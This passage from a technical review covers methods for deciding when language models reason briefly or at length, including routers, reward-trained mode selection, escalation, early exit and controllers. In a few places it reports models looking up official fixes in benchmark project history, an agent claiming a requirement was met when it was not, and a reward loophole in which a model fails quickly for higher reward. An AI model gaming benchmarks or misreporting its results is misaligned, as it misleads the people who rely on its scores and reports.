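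Choosing the mode by asking the 7B model how confident it was worked badly. On 500 maths problems, this method sent 77% to fast mode, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 82.6%, almost exactly the same as choosing modes at random with the same amount of compute. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 29.3%, slightly worse than choosing modes at random.

Methods that used the model's internal signals were safer, often because they rarely chose fast mode. Two of them kept accuracy on the maths problems within half a point of full reasoning, but chose fast mode only 8% of the time and saved about 5% of the tokens. The best result came from making the model produce a trial answer and measuring how widely its probabilities were spread over the possible tokens. On the science questions, this saved 21% of the tokens and kept accuracy at 48.0%, about seven points higher than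 choosing the mode by coin toss. However, Tan and colleagues found that no method was reliable across models and tests.

### Training the model to choose for itself

Developers can also train the model to choose the mode, usually with the first token of its response. The simplest way is to have it imitate examples. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on short answers to questions labelled easy and full chains of thought for questions labelled hard. The trained model then chooses whether to open a thinking block.

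Imitation alone may not work well, though. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried a version of it on two DeepSeek models, using the mode that had more often been right on each training problem. Average accuracy on three maths tests fell by 5.1 points for the 1.5B model and 3.7 for the 7B.

Their own method, AdaptThink, uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. An answer that skips the thinking earns a bonus, δ, whether or not it is correct. Training therefore favours fast mode on a problem when

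p_fast + δ > p_slow

as long as p_fast + δ is also above the original model's accuracy on that problem. This is the decision rule again, with δ in place of C/V. At the main setting of δ = 0.05, the model should skip its reasoning unless that would cost more than five points of accuracy.

The original model always reasons, so on its own it would never produce a fast answer to learn from. AdaptThink therefore forces half of the training responses to start with the marker that ends the thinking, and the other half to start with a typical opening word such as "Alright".

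The trained 1.5B model used fast mode on 87% of grade-school problems, 77% of high-school competition problems and 40% of the harder AIME 2024 problems. On average, its responses were 53% shorter than the original model's and its accuracy was 2.4 points higher.

That comparison is generous to fast mode, because the model also had extra training in maths. A version with δ = 0 had the same training with no bonus for skipping, and is a fairer baseline:

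| δ | Fast mode on AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average accuracy, compared with the original | Average length, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 34.8% | +5.5 points | −32.8% |
| 0.02 | 21.3% | 31.3% | +2.9 points | −38.6% |
| 0.05 | 40.4% | 31.0% | +2.4 points | −53.0% |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 26.7% | −0.5 points | −64.5% |

Compared with that baseline, the 0.05 setting gave shorter answers but was about three points less accurate, which may be a good trade. Even with no bonus, the model used fast mode on 70% of the grade-school problems and half of the high-school ones, which suggests that long reasoning helped little on those problems.

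Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, reward the choice differently. Their model begins each response with one of two control tokens, for short or long. It first learns both styles by copying a reasoning model and a concise one. In reinforcement learning, a correct short answer then earns 1, a correct long answer earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer of either length loses 1. With a little algebra, long reasoning has the higher expected reward when

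p_slow × (1 − γ/2) > p_fast

The required gain is therefore a fraction of slow mode's accuracy, rather than a fixed number of points. Even a small gain is enough on a problem that slow mode rarely solves. This fits the results on AIME 2024, where the 1.5B model reasoned at length on every problem but solved only 27% of them.

Fang and colleagues also ran into a general problem with this kind of training. The model chooses a mode with a single control token, which is followed by hundreds or thousands of other tokens. The standard algorithm averages the training signal over the whole response, so the control token gets very little of it, especially in long responses. Within 120 training steps, their model had almost stopped reasoning at length, on hard and easy problems alike. They solved this by giving the control token its own fixed weight in training.

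The finished Thinkless model used long reasoning on 13% of grade-school problems and was slightly more accurate than the original (84.2% against 83.5%), using a third of the tokens. On high-school competition problems, it used long reasoning about half the time, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. A separate 7B model used as a router did slightly better than Thinkless on the grade-school problems, but sent fewer than half of the AIME problems to slow mode. Some of Thinkless's savings came from training that shortened its long reasoning. On AIME, where it never chose short answers, its output still fell from about 18,000 tokens to 7,100.

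Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, wanted to avoid that side effect. If a reward for brevity covers the whole response, they argue, training discourages long reasoning even when it is needed and correct. In ADaPT the efficiency reward applies only to the first token, which chooses the mode. Every later token counts towards correctness alone. The reward for choosing slow mode is

r = α(γ − p_fast) + (1 − α)(p_slow − p_fast)

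The second term is the gain from slow mode, as in the decision rule. The first term adds a reward whenever fast mode's accuracy is below a required level, γ, whether or not slow mode would do better. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.8 and both modes solve a problem 30% of the time, then r is 0.25, and training would encourage slow mode on that problem even though slow mode is no more accurate.

Qwen2.5 7B trained with ADaPT averaged 1,031 tokens and 62.7% accuracy over seven tests. The same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used 1,540 tokens and scored 63.3%. The ADaPT model scored 63.7% when made to reason at length on every problem, so the training doesn't seem to have weakened its slow mode.

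The ADaPT model chose between fast and slow reasoning better than chance on some tests. On grade-school problems and the easier competition problems, it scored about four points higher than random choice would have with the same amount of compute. On a set of olympiad problems, random choice would have done equally well. ADaPT's experiments stop at 7B models, so they don't show whether a larger model would choose better.

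ADaPT has a practical advantage over AdaptThink because an operator can adjust how readily the finished model enters slow mode without more training, by changing the probability at which the mode token takes effect. In AdaptThink, changing the trade-off between compute and accuracy requires retraining with a different δ.

Researchers have built similar methods for models that read images. Most of these also have the model generate responses during training, whereas *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses fast and slow responses prepared in advance.

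### Starting cheap and retrying

Escalation requires only a way to tell whether the first answer was good enough, not a prediction. The most detailed evidence on escalation comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested eight models in 2026: three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Sun and colleagues ran each model at several effort levels on four benchmarks. In two of these, the model gives a single answer to each question: AIME 2026, with 30 maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 science questions. In the other two, the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many turns. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks. They used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, each of which requires fixes to a real software project. At every effort level, they ran each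 maths problem ten times and each science question four times, but each agent task only once because of the cost.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models lost at least one task this way between their lowest and highest levels. When GPT-5.6-sol went from "high" to "xhigh", the highest level tested for that model, it solved five new tasks but lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

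With one run per task, that drop is weak evidence of harm. If each of the 13 tasks that changed were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues also looked at another benchmark, DeepSWE, with four runs of each of its 113 software tasks at each effort level. Losses occurred there at about the rate expected by chance. A single run at top effort may therefore fail where a lower-effort run would have succeeded, but these results don't show that more reasoning made any particular task harder to solve.

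There is better evidence that high effort wastes money on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues compared what each model cost to run on the tasks it solved at every effort level. For GPT-5.6-sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. In the most extreme case across all the models, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

Switching reasoning off sometimes raised the cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it made an average of 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call resends the task's growing history to the model, and the customer pays for that text too. As a result, these tasks cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort.

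Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up the answer. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include the project's history, which can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. With the history available, its success rate rose from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the success rate was 59.1% at both levels. A developer who used the original figures in the decision rule would have paid for a 16-point gain that disappeared when the model couldn't look up the fix.

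Sun and colleagues next asked the models to choose their own effort level. The prompt described the task, listed the levels and told the model to pick the lowest one that would solve it. Overall, the results were no better than assigning levels at random. Thinkless and ADaPT did better on maths, but those models had been trained to make the choice, using feedback from thousands of attempts.

Escalation did much better. It started each task at the lowest effort level with reasoning on, and retried at the highest level only if the benchmark's own grader rejected the result. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% at a fixed xhigh effort level to 88.6% with escalation, and the cost fell by 17.4%, including failed first attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 76.1% to 83.0% at 8.7% lower cost. These success rates leave out one of the 89 tasks.

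DeepSeek V4 Flash was one of the other four models that became more accurate at a higher cost, with an increase of 88%. On the other three benchmarks, the median saving ranged from 15.5% to 41.5%.

On the full set of 89 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 85.4% when fixed at "high", which was better than when fixed at "xhigh". Escalation's advantage over the best single setting is therefore closer to three points than to six.

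Escalation also could not have scored lower than top effort in this study, because Sun and colleagues reconstructed it from their earlier runs and counted a task as solved if either the low run or the top run had solved it. The savings are a real finding, but the consistent improvement in accuracy follows from this scoring rule and a perfect grader.

A second attempt is an advantage in itself, whatever the effort level. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues used the repeated DeepSWE runs to compare three ways of making up to two attempts. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task:

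| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Starting at the top effort level was always the most accurate and most expensive option. The decision rule can show whether the extra accuracy is worth the money for a given use. For GPT-5.6-sol, starting at the top level instead of at low effort costs an extra $2.25 per task and raises the success rate by 3.1 percentage points, so it is worth paying for only if a solved task is worth more than about $73. Retrying at the top level instead of at low effort costs an extra $2.11 and raises the success rate by 17.2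 points, so it is worth paying for if a solved task is worth more than about $12.

Escalation also sends slow mode problems that it can't solve, because a failed check shows only that the first answer is wrong. A perfect router would keep those problems in fast mode. In Xing and colleagues' set of 7,500 problems, a perfect check would send 3,747 to slow mode, and 2,887 of them (77%) would fail again. The final accuracy would match the perfect router's, but slow mode would run on half of the problems instead of 11.5%.

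### When the check misses errors

Outside benchmarks, answers often have no grader. Software may have tests and a calculation may have a known total, but for most questions the only available check is another judgement by a model, often the same model that gave the answer.

Sun and colleagues found cases where such self-checking failed. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol at the highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the grader found that it didn't, while the low-effort run passed. Agents spent more steps on verification at higher effort, both on tasks they solved at either level and on tasks they failed at either level.

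Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, train the model to do the checking itself. Their training task has four stages:

1. The model gives a fast answer within a strict token limit.
2. It evaluates that answer.
3. It refines the answer with longer reasoning.
4. It condenses the refined reasoning into precise steps.

*Thinker* gives each stage its own reward and doesn't let a later stage's reward count toward an earlier one. Otherwise, the model could be rewarded for a careless fast answer because the slow stage corrected it. Once trained, the model goes through the stages without access to the correct answer, so the method can be used when that answer is unknown, unlike Sun and colleagues' version of escalation.

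The method raised average accuracy from 45.9% to 51.0% for a 1.5B DeepSeek model, and from 25.6% to 27.3% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. For the Qwen model, the fast answer alone scored 25.2%, so the later stages added only about two points. Either the evaluation missed most of the wrong answers or the slow stage couldn't repair them, and we can't tell which from the final accuracy.

Final accuracy depends heavily on the check that decides which answers go to slow mode. Suppose fast mode answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and slow mode corrects half of the wrong answers it receives. A perfect check would send all 200 wrong answers to slow mode, which would correct 100 of them and raise accuracy from 80% to 90%.

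Now suppose the check passes 60% of the wrong answers. It lets 120 through and sends only 80 to slow mode, which corrects 40. The final accuracy is 84%, and 120 of the 160 remaining errors have passed the check.

In general, if fast mode's accuracy is p, the check catches a share d of the wrong answers and slow mode repairs a share r of those it receives, then

final accuracy = p + (1 − p) × d × r

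and the share of the remaining errors that passed the check is (1 − d) / (1 − d × r). A better slow mode raises r, but it can do nothing about the errors that never reach it. If slow mode repaired every answer it received, the weak check would still hold accuracy down to 88%, and every remaining error would be one that had passed.

Those errors may do more harm than ordinary ones, because someone who knows that the system checks its answers has a reason to trust the ones that pass, and the 120 wrong answers look the same as the 800 right ones. If the check relies on the model's own confidence, the errors that get through are the ones the model was confident about.

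A check can also reject right answers. If it rejects 10% of the 800 right answers in the example, slow mode receives another 80 questions, which doubles the number of retries. If slow mode gets one in ten of those wrong, eight right answers become wrong and accuracy falls from 84% to 83.2%. A developer can measure both kinds of mistake before release by running fast mode on problems with known answers and counting the wrong answers the check passes and the right ones it rejects.

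## Changing the mode while the model is reasoning

A controller that acts after the model has started writing can respond to events that a router can't detect, such as an approach failing or an answer appearing. These events affect how much more reasoning is worthwhile, so that amount changes as the model writes.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, measured how much a model could gain by stopping its reasoning at the right point. They let DeepSeek's 14B model finish its reasoning, cut each chain of thought at points between 20% and 90% of the way through, and made the model answer from what remained. On AIME 2024, about three quarters of the problems had a cut that led to a right answer, and 37% had one in the first half of the reasoning. The model solved a few problems only when stopped early. Stopping at the best point on every problem would have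 reduced computation by 40% and improved accuracy by 11%.

The best point to stop reasoning varied a lot. After a fifth of its reasoning, the model could already give 61% of the right answers it eventually reached on 500 competition problems, but only 35% on graduate-level science questions, so no fixed cutoff suits both. Yang and colleagues also needed the answer key to find these points, and a controller in actual use doesn't have one.

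*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, in five models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. Some of that text was padding, and some was checking that happened to find no errors.

### Stopping at a confident trial answer

Yang and colleagues' method, Dynamic Early Exit, needs no training. It watches for words such as "Wait", which often mark the start of a re-examination, and does the following at each one:

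1. It replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
2. It takes the probability of the most likely token at each position in that answer and averages them. This average is the confidence, C.
3. If C is above a threshold, it closes the thinking block and the model gives its answer. Otherwise it discards the trial answer, and the model carries on reasoning.

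For example, if a trial answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93, C is 0.96, and with a threshold of 0.95 the reasoning would end there.

In the first tests, on four sizes of DeepSeek model, this shortened the chain of thought by 31% to 43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. In Yang and colleagues' 2026 version, which covers 11 models and ten benchmarks, it shortened the chain of thought by an average of 19% to 80% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

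A low baseline may explain part of the early gains. In Yang and colleagues' test, the 7B model solved 26.7% of the AIME problems with full reasoning, using an average of 3,787 tokens. In *MixReasoning* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the same model had a limit of 16,384 tokens and solved 52.0%, using an average of 10,893. Yang and colleagues' test probably had a tighter limit that cut off many full-length attempts before they reached an answer. If so, any method that made the model answer sooner would have looked good.

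When Min and colleagues reran the method on the 7B model, it averaged 57.9% accuracy over five tests, compared with 58.0% with full reasoning, and used 21.5% fewer tokens. On Nvidia's 8B Nemotron model, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 61.2%. Token use rose by 30.7% because the trial answers also used tokens.

The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't release. *Entropy After ‹/Think› for reasoning model early exit* (2025) avoids this problem by using a small stand-in model. It measures how spread out the probabilities are just after a marker that ends the thinking. It used a local 4B model this way to decide when to stop Anthropic's Claude 3.7. On two maths benchmarks, the paper's method saved 12% to 22% of the tokens without loss of accuracy.

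### Exits that cut off a correction

An early exit is most harmful when it stops at a wrong answer that the model would have later corrected. To count these cases, Min and colleagues took complete chains of thought from five models on five benchmarks and had each model give a trial answer at every step. When confidence first passed 0.95, the trial answer was wrong 44% of the time. In 42% of those wrong cases, the complete chain of thought ended with the right answer.

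Out of 100 such exits, then, roughly 19 would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Another 25 would have stopped at a wrong answer that full reasoning would not have fixed, which saves tokens without lowering accuracy. A rule that stopped after three identical trial answers in a row did worse, since 64% of its exits were at wrong answers and full reasoning would have corrected 55% of those.

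These figures probably overstate the harm from Dynamic Early Exit as Yang and colleagues designed it. Min and colleagues tested the threshold at every step rather than only at words like "Wait", which gave it more chances to trigger an exit wrongly. They also didn't count cases where an early exit keeps a right answer that the model would later have changed to a wrong one. Such cases would help explain why accuracy on the 7B model barely changed in the rerun.

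The share of exits at wrong answers rose from 28% on the 500 competition problems to 61% on AIME 2025. Exiting early prevented the most corrections in Qwen3-30B, the most accurate of the five models, which would have fixed 57% of its wrong exits. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. Min and colleagues tried values from 0.93 to 0.97 with the 7B model on two hard benchmarks, but none was both safe and efficient.

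*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of misleading agreement between trial answers. A geometry problem asks for a cosine, and the right answer is −24/25. When asked for a trial answer every 64 tokens, the 7B DeepSeek model repeated one wrong value for nearly half of its chain of thought, having first produced it before doing any real work on the problem. The prompt required an answer, so the model gave one in a plausible format while its reasoning continued.

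*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared many such methods on two newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B. It sorted their failures into exiting too early, reasoning past a right answer without recovering it, and continually alternating between right and wrong answers. Exiting too early was the most common failure for most methods. It made up a smaller share of failures for Dynamic Early Exit and a large share for CoDE-Stop, a method from Razaviyayn and Feizi's *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026). CoDE-Stop tracks how confidence changes over the whole chain of thought instead of looking at one value, and cuts token use by 25% to 50%.

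Min and colleagues' own remedy, PUMA, waits until the reasoning has stopped adding anything new. A small model compares each step with the one before. When two steps are very similar, PUMA prompts the reasoning model for a trial answer. It ends the reasoning only if confidence is above 0.98 and the next check gives the same answer with about the same confidence. A fallback also ends long runs of repetition. Across five models, PUMA saved 26% of the tokens while maintaining average accuracy. Without the similarity test, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

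The instructions for labelling PUMA's training data count a step as redundant if it mainly verifies earlier work. PUMA can therefore treat the start of a check as a possible stopping point, and only its confidence and agreement tests can then prevent it from cutting the check short. With PUMA, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell by 2.0 points for the 7B model and 2.7 points for Qwen3-30B.

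### Switching between concise and detailed passages

An early exit is a single, irreversible decision, whereas MixReasoning, a method by Lu and colleagues, switches back and forth between concise and detailed writing within one chain of thought. They trained a small set of add-on weights on short, correct solutions. The model writes concisely when these weights are at full strength and reasons in detail, as the original model does, when they are set to zero.

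The switch depends on how sure the model is of its next words, not of its answer. At each token, the system takes the k most likely candidates and computes

c = −(1/k) × Σ log p

where p is each candidate's probability. The score is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms. The system averages c over the last 16 tokens. If the average falls below a low threshold, the model switches to detailed reasoning, and when it rises above a slightly higher one, the model goes back to concise writing. On each switch to detailed reasoning, the system also deletes the last 16 tokens so that the model can write that passage again.

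With MixReasoning, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.3% over four benchmarks, compared with 77.4% for full reasoning and 62.7% for concise writing throughout. It used 27% fewer tokens than full reasoning. It wrote 54% of its tokens in detailed mode on AIME 2024 and 29% on grade-school maths.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the switches mattered. On AIME 2024, switching at random used almost the same number of tokens as MixReasoning (8,936 against 8,873) but scored 43.7%, compared with 67.3% for MixReasoning. Switching to detailed reasoning when confidence was high scored 38.3%. MixReasoning's advantage over random switching is far clearer than the advantage most routers had over chance when they used only the question.

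The model's confidence tended to be low during planning, key calculations and checking, so MixReasoning should preserve many of the passages where self-correction happens. It is weaker against mistakes the model makes with high confidence, because these don't trigger the switch. If confidence drops 200 tokens later, the system rewrites only the most recent 16 tokens. The model can still go back and find the mistake, but nothing prompts it to.

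### MetaCtrl, a separate controller

Another option is to give the decision to a second model. Tan and colleagues describe one such method, FlashThink, which asks a verification model after each thought whether the reasoning can stop. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, give the second model more choices and train it to use them. The model that solves the problem, called the reasoner, stays frozen, meaning that its weights never change. The process runs as follows:

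1. The reasoner writes its first passage without interference, up to a paragraph break at the end of a sentence.
2. The controller, a 4B model, reads the problem and the reasoning so far and picks one of four actions.
3. The system adds that action's instruction to the text, and the reasoner continues to the next suitable paragraph break.
4. The controller chooses again, until the reasoner finishes.

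The four actions are:

- continue, which adds nothing
- fast-think, which asks for only the essential derivation, with no repetition
- skip-think, which asks for the minimum necessary reasoning on the way to the answer
- stop-think, which states that the reasoning is sufficient and asks for a brief conclusion

Stop-think keeps everything the reasoner has written and allows it a short closing passage.

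Wen and colleagues trained the controller on 7,500 maths problems with DeepSeek's 7B model as the reasoner, then used it with other reasoners without further training. Average accuracy over four maths and science benchmarks was as follows (one of the four differs between the DeepSeek and Qwen models):

| Reasoner | Alone | With MetaCtrl | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47.3% |
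| DeepSeek 32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −53.7% |

The 32B model's results only partly support Wen and colleagues' claim that MetaCtrl consistently improves accuracy. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, while its other three scores rose by about a point or less. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall amounts to one problem. This is better evidence that the controller didn't improve the 32B model's accuracy than that it reduced it. Halving the tokens at equal accuracy is still a good result.

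The gain on the 7B model also needs caution. The largest part of it came from graduate-level science questions, where the score rose from 32.8% to 42.4%. Min and colleagues measured 49.0% for the same model on the same questions without a controller. They sampled the model's tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, whereas Wen and colleagues always took the most likely token. Wen and colleagues also took most of their comparison scores from earlier papers. MetaCtrl may have recovered accuracy that their setup had lost.

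Training mattered more than the controller's size. When Wen and colleagues used five much stronger general-purpose models as the controller, all five lowered the 7B reasoner's score on the 500 competition problems, with GPT-5.6-luna reducing it from 85.2% to 76.4%. The small controller had the same fault before training, choosing fast-think 87% of the time on the hardest of these problems. Much of what it learned was to let the reasoner continue, which it chose 77% of the time after training.

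Two variations are relevant to self-correction. When the controller acted at words like "Wait" instead of at paragraph breaks, accuracy on the competition problems fell to 71.2%, probably because the model often uses these words just before checking its work, which is when the instruction to hurry then arrives. Wen and colleagues also tried adding a fifth action that prompted the model to check its work. Accuracy fell and answers grew longer on every benchmark, which suggests that the model's own checks were better timed than the ones the controller prompted.

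The second model takes memory and time, but shortening the reasoning saved more time than the second model added. With both models on one graphics processor, the average time per problem fell by 50% to 73%.

### How the reward treats a late correction

MetaCtrl's controller learns from the results of its choices. For each training problem, the system produces eight traces, each a complete run of reasoning and answer, and scores them with this reward:

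R = 1 + 0.5 × e if the answer is right

R = −1 if the answer is wrong

Here e measures brevity among the right traces only:

e = (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

L is the number of tokens the reasoner wrote, and L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct traces for that problem. The shortest therefore scores 1.5 and the longest scores 1. If all the correct traces are equally long, e is 0. Training then compares each score with the average for the problem. It makes the controller's choices in above-average traces more likely and those in below-average traces less likely.

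A plain length penalty works differently. Suppose it takes 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts the number of tokens divided by 5,000. The table scores four invented traces under both rules, with the difference from the average in brackets:

| Trace | Plain penalty | MetaCtrl |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.80 (+0.53) | 1.50 (+0.81) |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.40 (+0.13) | 1.25 (+0.56) |
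| Right, 5,000 tokens | 0.00 (−0.28) | 1.00 (+0.31) |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.10 (−0.38) | −1.00 (−1.69) |

Suppose the 5,000-token trace is long because the model made an error, noticed it late and fixed it. The plain penalty scores this trace below average, almost as low as the quick wrong answer, so training discourages the choices that allowed the correction. If the correction had taken 6,000 tokens, the trace would have scored −0.20, lower than the wrong answer. Under MetaCtrl's rule, the late correction still scores well above average, and the wrong answer scores by far the lowest.

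The protection disappears when every trace is right. Without the wrong trace, MetaCtrl's average rises to 1.25 and the 5,000-token trace falls to 0.25 below the average. The lower score is reasonable if the extra length was padding, but the rule doesn't distinguish padding from a correction that the other traces didn't need. If every trace is wrong, all the scores equal the average and the controller learns nothing from the problem.

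The size of the brevity bonus matters too. When Wen and colleagues doubled it from 0.5 to 1, the reasoner did worse than with no controller on four of five benchmarks, falling from 73.5% to 59.0% on one set of competition problems. Raising the reward for a right answer from 1 to 1.5 improved three of the five scores but lowered AIME 2024 from 56.7% to 40.7%. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that the AIME scores are noisy, that performance is sensitive to the exact reward values, or both.

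*Know When to Stop* (2026) uses a narrower penalty, aimed at traces in which the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The method extracts each answer the model commits to and looks for a right one followed by a wrong final answer. A trace that goes from wrong to right doesn't match this pattern, however long it is. The penalty needs an answer key, but only during training.

### Compressing only mastered problems

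*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) trains the reasoner itself and penalizes length only on problems the model has mastered. At each training step, the model attempts a problem eight times. If any attempt fails, length has no effect on the reward. If all eight succeed, attempts up to the median length keep their full reward of 1. Beyond the median, the reward falls linearly to 0 at the length of the longest attempt.

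In the four-trace example, the one wrong answer turns off the penalty, so all three right traces score 1. Without the wrong trace, the 5,000-token trace would score 0, while the 1,000-token and 3,000-token traces would still score 1. A late correction therefore loses its entire reward only on problems that the model always solves.

Li and colleagues trained a 7B model from Xiaomi in this way. Responses to AIME problems became 19% shorter with a loss of 0.3 points of accuracy, and 34% shorter with a loss of 2.5. Responses also became shorter on tasks outside the training, by 32% for programming and 23% for instruction following. Programming accuracy rose by 3.7 points because some answers that had been too long for the limit now fit.

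Li and colleagues recommend a further round of training for accuracy alone, but this undoes much of the reduction in length. In a 30B Qwen model, 15 steps of compression cut length by 21%, but the reduction shrank to 10% after the accuracy round and 3% after a second full cycle. Accuracy ended more than a point higher than at the start. Words such as "but" and "however" became rarer during compression and came back afterwards. These words often introduce a change of mind, so compression may have removed some self-correction even under this cautious scheme, though word counts are not enough to confirm this.

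When compression went on too long, the model always collapsed into giving wrong answers with no reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute this to a loophole in the reward: a problem that the model fails every time carries no length penalty, so failing quickly can earn more reward than solving it at length. Length alone gives no warning, because it improves steadily until the collapse. They avoid the collapse by tracking accuracy on separate test problems and stopping the compression when accuracy starts a sustained decline.

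### Errors the model is sure of

Neither MetaCtrl's reward nor Li and colleagues' reward depends on stated confidence, so a wrong answer that begins "I'm not certain, but" scores the same as one given flatly. Training therefore doesn't directly encourage the model to keep expressing doubt. MetaCtrl's stop-think instruction may also remove expressions of doubt, since it states that the reasoning is sufficient and calls for only the conclusion. Wen and colleagues report accuracy and length, which can't show whether the instruction has this effect.

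Methods that stop on confidence have the opposite problem, because they rely on it completely. The confidence of a trial answer measures how predictable the answer is from the text so far. If a model wrongly adds up the seats to get 422 and then writes "422 − 37 = 385", 385 is highly predictable, and its confidence will probably be close to 1. The earlier mistake doesn't lower the confidence, because the subtraction is correct. Raising the threshold would mostly prevent stops at less confident answers, and the model would still stop at this one.

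*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning models are overconfident, particularly when they are wrong. Instead of relying on the model's confidence in its answer, it asks the model whether its reasoning so far is sufficient to derive that answer. The same model makes both judgements, so an undetected error can distort both. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) instead trains a small classifier on the model's hidden states to estimate whether an intermediate answer is correct. The classifier's estimates were well calibrated, and it might catch some errors that the answer's probabilities don't reveal, but it requires access to the model's internals and examples with known answers.

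An operator can also accept that some early exits will be wrong and limit how many. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, cap the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right and early exit gets wrong. A 5% cap allows at most 50 such losses in 1,000 questions. Their procedure tries versions of a trained stopping rule and a fixed token budget on sample questions from the operator's own workload, keeps those that statistical tests show to be within the cap, and picks the one that uses the fewest tokens. Neither method saved more tokens in every case. On maths with Qwen3 models, the trained rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens than the fixed budget, and accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning.

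The guarantee holds only for questions like those in the sample. When Dong and colleagues applied a stopping rule to a different task, losses exceeded the cap in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new task brought losses back under control, but to do this an operator has to know that the task has changed and have questions from the new task with known answers.

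## Counting the corrections that shorter reasoning loses

Dong and colleagues' procedure caps how many right answers an early exit may lose. To choose a sensible cap, or to judge any other way of shortening a model's reasoning, a developer needs to know how often the model corrects a wrong answer when it reasons without interruption, and how often it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

### The four-way count

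The developer runs slow mode to the end on problems with known answers and records the first complete answer in each trace and the final one. Suppose a model works on 1,000 problems and 700 of its first answers are right. By the end of its reasoning, it has repaired 90 of the 300 wrong ones and spoiled 20 of the right ones:

| First answer | Final answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 680 |
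| Wrong | Right | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 210 |

Full reasoning gets 770 problems right, and stopping at the first answer gets 700, which is 70 fewer. If each problem comes from a different person, stopping early gives 90 people a wrong answer that full reasoning would have corrected, and 20 people a right answer that full reasoning would have changed to a wrong one.

Average accuracy shows only the net improvement of 70 answers. It would be the same if the model had repaired 70 and spoiled none, or repaired 250 and spoiled 180. In the second case, the developer would gain a lot by finding out which answers the model should leave alone.

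Training can also change these groups without changing the average. Suppose that after training on shorter reasoning, the same model gets 765 first answers right, repairs 10 and spoils 5. It still scores 770, but it now repairs 4% of its wrong first answers instead of 30%. The loss will show on harder problems. If only half of its first answers were right, repairs would add 15 percentage points at the old rate and about 2 at the new one.

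Whether reflection helps depends on how good the first answers are. If p is the share of right first answers, r the share of wrong ones that the model repairs and s the share of right ones that it spoils, then reflection changes accuracy by

(1 − p) × r − p × s

In the first example, r is 30% and s is about 2.9%, so reflection adds seven points to accuracy. With the same rates and 95% of first answers right, it would subtract about one point. The gains and losses balance when p is about 91%. Real rates vary with difficulty, so a developer should measure them separately for each kind of problem.

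To find the first complete answer in a long trace, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a second language model in *First Try Matters*. They gave it the problem and the line-numbered trace, and had it list every line that stated an answer. The second model only has to recognise what would count as an answer, not solve the problem. People checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94% of them.

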